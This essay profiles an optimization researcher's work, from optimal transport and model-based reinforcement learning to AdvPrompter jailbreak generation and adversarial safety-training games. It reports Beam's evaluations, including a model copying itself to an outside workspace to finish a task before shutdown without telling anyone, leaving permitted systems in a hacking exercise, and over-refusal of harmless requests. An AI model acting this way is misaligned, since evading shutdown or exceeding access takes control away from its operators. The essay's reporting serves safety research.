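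This approach is less attractive when the model has to learn during the job it is meant to speed up. In one *Meta Optimal Transport* experiment, a predictor trained alongside an image classifier and replaced 15 of every 20 solver steps. Each pass through the CIFAR-100 image collection took 14.2 seconds instead of 14.4. On a related collection with 40% of the labels deliberately corrupted, accuracy fell from 87.1% to 83.6%. The method also needs every problem to have the same number of points, which *Amortized Optimal Transport from Sliced Potentials* (2026) attributes to the difficulty of designing networks for inputs of varying size.

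*AlgoTune* (2025) is a benchmark that tests whether language models can make general-purpose numerical software faster. Ori Press was the first of its 24 authors and Amos the second. The others include Stellato and Arman Zharmagambetov, who worked with Amos on AdvPrompter, a method for attacking language models. The NeurIPS conference accepted the paper in 2025.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning relies heavily on amortized optimization, though its researchers rarely use the term. A policy is a network that takes a situation and predicts the action with the highest expected reward, which is the solution to an optimization problem. In model-based reinforcement learning, the system also learns to predict how its surroundings will respond and can use those predictions to plan.

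As with the electricity forecasts, engineers usually train the predictive model for accuracy and hope that good decisions follow. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) tested whether more accurate models earn more reward, using 1,000 models of a pole balanced on a cart and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. They tended to when the researchers measured accuracy on data from expert performances, but there was no clear relationship when the data covered the full range of possible situations.

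They also built a counterexample. They took a cart model that earned a reward of 176, close to expert level, and searched for changes to its last layer, which held only about 1% of the parameters, that would lower the reward without making the model's predictions less accurate. The reward fell to 98 while measured accuracy rose slightly. Ordinary training doesn't search for such bad models, so the result doesn't show how often the problem occurs, but it does show that accurate predictions don't guarantee good control.

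They proposed giving more weight to data near the best path, which helped when data were scarce but required knowing that path in advance. Three years later, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) still described how best to train these models as an open question. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that the mismatch is tolerable in a single fixed task but becomes critical when the environment changes.

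Amos returned to the subject in a paper that came out after he had left Meta, though it still lists him there. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied systems that search through possible plans before acting. They first showed that search can fail even with a perfect model. Imagine a chain of decisions with ten options each, where a single wrong choice loses everything. The chance that at least one of m random plans gets all n choices right is

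1 − (1 − 1/10ⁿ)ᵐ

With 1,000 plans, the chance is 63% for three decisions but one in ten million for ten. This is an extreme case because practical systems use a policy to suggest promising plans, but it helps explain why they usually look only about three steps ahead.

The experiments compared TD-MPC2, which was designed to use search, with MR.Q, a similar system that was not. Their predictive models were about equally accurate. Search improved TD-MPC2 on nearly all the tasks in one standard collection, but adding the same search to MR.Q made it worse on all of them.

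Chang and colleagues traced the damage to the value function, a network that estimates how much reward will follow a plan. Suppose ten plans are all worth 5, and each estimate is off by up to 1 in either direction. The plan with the highest estimate will nearly always be one that the network overrates. Search makes this worse because it finds actions unlike those the value function was trained on.

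In reinforcement learning, the objective is itself a learned estimate, so a more thorough search may only find the estimate's errors. The transport work did not have this problem because the solver could check its answer against the exact function it was optimizing. Amos had warned in the tutorial that directly optimizing an estimated value could produce a policy that scored well on the estimate but failed on the real system.

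The remedy in the 2026 paper is to train ten value functions and use the lowest estimate. The resulting system, MRS.Q, was tested on more than 50 tasks in four groups and had the highest average score in three of them. Its lead was large only for simulated humanoids with hands, where it scored 0.58 and the next best system scored 0.44. In the group where search had hurt MR.Q on every task, MRS.Q scored 0.81, much better than MR.Q with ordinary search (0.65) but still below MR.Q without search (0.84). MRS.Q also needs considerably more computation than MR.Q.

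## How did he come to work on language-model attacks and alignment?

Amos does not seem to have explained publicly how he came to study attacks on language models. The best evidence is his papers and talks, which suggest that he came to the subject through optimization and worked on it with people he already knew.

### From integer programs to prompts

Amos co-wrote *CombOptNet* (2021) and *Landscape Surrogate* (2023), which are about optimization rather than safety. Anselm Paulus was the lead author of *CombOptNet*, and Amos was fourth of five. The paper showed how a neural network can learn the constraints of an integer program, an optimization problem whose answers must be whole numbers. Arman Zharmagambetov was the lead author of *Landscape Surrogate*, Amos was second, and Yuandong Tian was last. Their method trains a network to estimate how good a decision will be, so a slow solver runs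 less often during training.

An adversarial prompt is text meant to make a language model behave in a way its developers tried to prevent. In 2024 the four of them and Chuan Guo released AdvPrompter, which trains one language model to write such prompts for another. The machine-learning conference ICML published it in 2025. Amos's CV marks Paulus and Zharmagambetov as joint first authors and pairs Amos and Tian at the end, which probably means they supervised the project. Amos was also second of five authors on AdvPrefix, a NeurIPS 2025 paper on the objectives that such attacks use.

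Finding a good prompt is an optimization problem too. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts. Amos presented prompting as a combinatorial problem of this kind in October 2024, in his talk *On LLM prompt optimization and amortization* at the Dagstuhl seminar *Machine Learning Augmented Algorithms for Combinatorial Optimization Problems*. Two of the seminar's four organizers, Bistra Dilkina and Tias Guns, had written optimization papers with him.

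His slides for the talk list AdvPrompter under amortized optimization, next to *Meta Optimal Transport*. That July, the mathematical programming conference ISMP 2024 had already listed a talk by him on both subjects, "Amortized optimization for optimal transport and LLM attacks".

Amos therefore most likely took up language-model attacks because he could apply methods he already used and work with existing collaborators, though this is an inference from the record. Kolter has also worked on such attacks, but there is no sign that he drew Amos into the subject. According to the CV, their last joint papers are from 2019.

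In his slides for *On prompt optimization and coding agents* (2026), Amos explains why the subject matters by giving examples of what people don't want language models to do, such as encourage self-harm, run malicious commands or reveal private health records. He also compares attackers with people looking for a better prompt. Both run the same kind of search, and developers can use the results of either to train a better model.

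### Training a model against its attackers

Developers can use AdvPrompter defensively by training a model on the attacks generated against it. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure, in which developers train an attacking model, train the defending model to resist its prompts, and repeat. This can make the defender more robust, but alternating between the two models is inefficient and can be unstable. Training on any fixed set of attacks also leaves a model exposed to kinds of attack it has not seen.

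The paper instead proposes training the two models at the same time, as players in a game. Paulus and Zharmagambetov contributed equally to the technical work, and Amos was the third of seven authors. ICML published the paper in 2026.

The attacker receives a request and rewrites it without changing what it asks for. The defender sees only the rewritten version. Their aims depend on the original request:

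| Original request | Defender's aim | Attacker's aim |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Offer safe, related information instead | Make the defender comply |
| Harmless | Give a direct, helpful answer | Make the defender hold back |

The second row stops the defender from winning by refusing everything. Under the rules in the table, the attacker has to make a harmful request look harmless or a harmless one look harmful. If the attacker's aims were simply the reverse of the defender's, it could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good way to deflect a harmful request.

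For each request, the attacker writes two versions and the defender answers each twice. A third language model, the judge, picks the better answer to each version, then compares the two winning answers to decide which version worked better for the attacker. A version that changes the meaning of the request loses to one that doesn't. Paulus and colleagues used comparisons because language models tend to score single answers inconsistently, and a model in training can learn to exploit the inconsistencies.

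In the main version of the method, the defender's loss for each pair of answers is

−log σ(β[log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l))])

The answer the judge preferred is w, and the other is l. The defender now gives an answer probability p, and gave it p₀ before this training began. The sigmoid function is σ, and β is a constant set to 0.1. At the start p equals p₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the loss falls to 0.626. A larger β would keep the defender closer to the original model. The attacker trains with the same formula, using its rewritten requests in place of answers.

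### What the game achieved

The team trained two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5 7B from Alibaba and Llama 3.1 8B from Meta. The table gives the main results in percent. The first four rows show how often each model gave a harmful answer to a fixed set of adversarial prompts, so lower is better. In the other rows, higher is better.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
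|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers: HarmBench | 31.6 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 7.4 |
| Harmful answers: WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 6.4 |
| Harmful answers: Do Anything Now | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 42.0 |
| Harmful answers: WildGuardTest | 38.6 | 1.2 | 29.7 | 2.1 |
| General knowledge: MMLU | 71.8 | 71.8 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Quality of answers: Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 41.0 |
| Harmless requests answered: WildJailbreak | 100.0 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 69.9 |
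| Harmless requests answered: XSTest | 82.4 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 88.0 |

This is a very good trade for Qwen, which became much safer and lost almost nothing. Llama's results are more mixed. It went from answering nearly all the harmless WildJailbreak requests to answering 70% of them, though Paulus and colleagues call the loss of compliance slight. It also improved little on Do Anything Now, where an earlier method called Self-RedTeam got the rate down to 32.3%. But Self-RedTeam, which uses one model for both roles, made Llama much less useful, cutting its Arena-Hard score from 33.6 to 13.6.

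Real attackers can adapt their prompts to the model they are attacking. In the team's tests, adaptive attacks in readable language succeeded 7% to 13% of the time against the trained models, compared with 43% to 49% against the originals. Attacks using unreadable strings of characters still worked about a quarter of the time. The method was not designed to stop those, and Paulus and colleagues suggest that a separate filter could catch them.

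Further tests on Qwen suggest that training both models together was not the main reason for the improvement. With an attacker that never got better, the defender gave harmful answers 5.1%, 16.6% and 15.0% of the time on the first three tests in the table, which is between 82% and 99% of the full method's improvement. Two less prominent choices mattered more. When the judge scored answers one at a time instead of comparing them, the rates rose to 14.1%, 30.8% and 20.7%. They were higher still, at 19.9%, 49.5% and 25.0%, when the latest version of each model, rather than a running average of recent versions, generated the training examples. None of the three baselines in the main comparison included the alternating training that the game was meant to replace.

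Developers can use the attacker trained in the game for red-teaming, which means deliberately looking for inputs that make a model fail. The code for training such attackers is public. Paulus and colleagues recommend keeping the attackers in controlled settings for authorized testing.

### Whose preferences should a model follow?

The game assumes that one judge can say which answer is better. That works for obviously dangerous requests, but people disagree about many others. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. Amos was the fifth of its 14 authors, and the last was Maximilian Nickel, who had been writing papers with Amos since 2020.

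Developers often align a model by showing people several answers and recording which one they prefer. But people can only choose from the answers they are shown. Suppose someone asks how to look after an ageing parent, and all the answers recommend a good care home. A person who thinks children should care for their parents at home can pick the best-written answer, but a model trained on that choice cannot learn the person's view from it.

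Zhang, Milli and colleagues showed that models cannot learn certain preferences from data collected with existing methods. They released Community Alignment, a dataset collected with a strategy designed to capture a wider range of preferences. They see the ability to represent different preferences as an intermediate step, and do not argue that models should adopt every preference people have. Developers, they say, may still want to limit how far a model adapts to each user.

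### Reflection AI and open weights

An unofficial copy of Amos's homepage lists him as a member of technical staff in post-training at Reflection AI. Post-training comes after a language model has learned to predict text, and shapes how it follows instructions and behaves. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes him in a long alphabetical list of contributors without giving his role, so it is unclear what he did on Beam or whether he worked on its safety.

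Reflection's case for publishing weights is partly about power. On its research page, the company calls for superintelligence that is accessible to everyone and not "captured by a few". It also argues on safety grounds that outside researchers can inspect open models, find their weaknesses and help to fix them. There is a commercial reason too, because Beam gives an option to Western companies and governments that cannot or will not use Chinese models (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs*). Reflection's chief executive went further and said that only open intelligence can be owned (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*).

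Amos's research supports the safety argument for releasing weights, since the team could not have trained Qwen and Llama against attackers without access to theirs. But the same paper also illustrates the main argument against releasing them. The ordinary Llama model refused to write attacks, so Paulus and colleagues used a version that someone else had published with its safety training removed. This version gave harmful answers on HarmBench 64.5% of the time, compared with 25.0% for the original, and scored less than four points lower on the general knowledge test. A company that serves a model from its own computers can add filters or withdraw the model, but once the weights are public, it can't do either for the copies that other people run.

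### Beam's safety training and tests

Reflection trained one version of Beam for coding and reasoning and another for safety and alignment, then trained the final model to learn from both. In each round of the safety work, the team trained a model, looked for prompts that made it misbehave or refuse harmless requests, and added the successful ones to the data for the next round. This resembles the alternating training that Paulus and colleagues had tried to improve on.

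Beam had the same difficulty as Llama. During reinforcement learning, the safety version's score for refusing harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, but its score for answering harmless ones fell by 10.5%. Combining the two versions reversed much of this, lowering the refusal score by 4.4% and raising the answering score by 9.9%.

On Reflection's own test of sensitive subjects, the finished model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. Its refusal rate was the highest of the open-weight models compared, but it also failed to answer about one in eight clearly harmless requests. It refused or redirected 3.4% of 100,000 ordinary prompts from real users, about the same as other models. The comparison on sensitive subjects probably favors Beam, because the judge that rewarded it during training used much the same scoring rules as the test.

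Reflection AI also tested whether a persistent user could persuade a model to take harmful actions while using tools. This worked on Beam 14.5% of the time, and five of the 12 other models had lower rates. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Few attempts worked, but at least one succeeded in most scenarios outside biology and chemistry, and in fewer than half of the scenarios in those two fields.

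The most worrying results came from tests of whether Beam would weaken human control over it. In simulated office and computing tasks, it never resisted being shut down when nothing else was at stake, and it never interfered with monitoring. But in one scenario, it learned that it would be permanently shut down before it could finish its job. It began copying itself to an outside workspace so that the copy could finish, usually after noting that this was not allowed, and did not tell anyone. This was one of three scenarios on unauthorized persistence and accounted for all of Beam's 30% violation rate across them, so Beam probably did this in most runs of that scenario.

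Reflection says that Beam was trying to complete the task, not to preserve itself. Gray Swan found something similar in a hacking exercise. Beam stayed within the permitted systems in all five runs where it could succeed by doing so, and left them in four of five runs where it could not. Even if the motive is harmless, an operator who orders a shutdown needs it to work. These were small tests in artificial settings, and some other models avoided the violation only because they did not notice that the shutdown would interrupt them.

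Reflection nevertheless rated Beam's risk as "Limited" in all four of its categories: biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The rating means that Beam makes no material difference compared with similar open-weight models already available. This is plausible for weapons and cyberattacks, since Beam is not the strongest of these models. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, ranks it tenth among open-weight models on a general index of ability. In a small trial, 20 people without a scientific education spent five hours planning a dangerous laboratory procedure, half with Beam and half with Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and 17 of them scored zero.

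The comparison is less reassuring for loss of control, because the existence of other models that might also copy themselves does not help an operator stop this one. The standard can also weaken over time, because each model that passes is added to those the next one is compared with. Reflection is already training a larger model, which it hopes will bring open models closer to the best closed ones.
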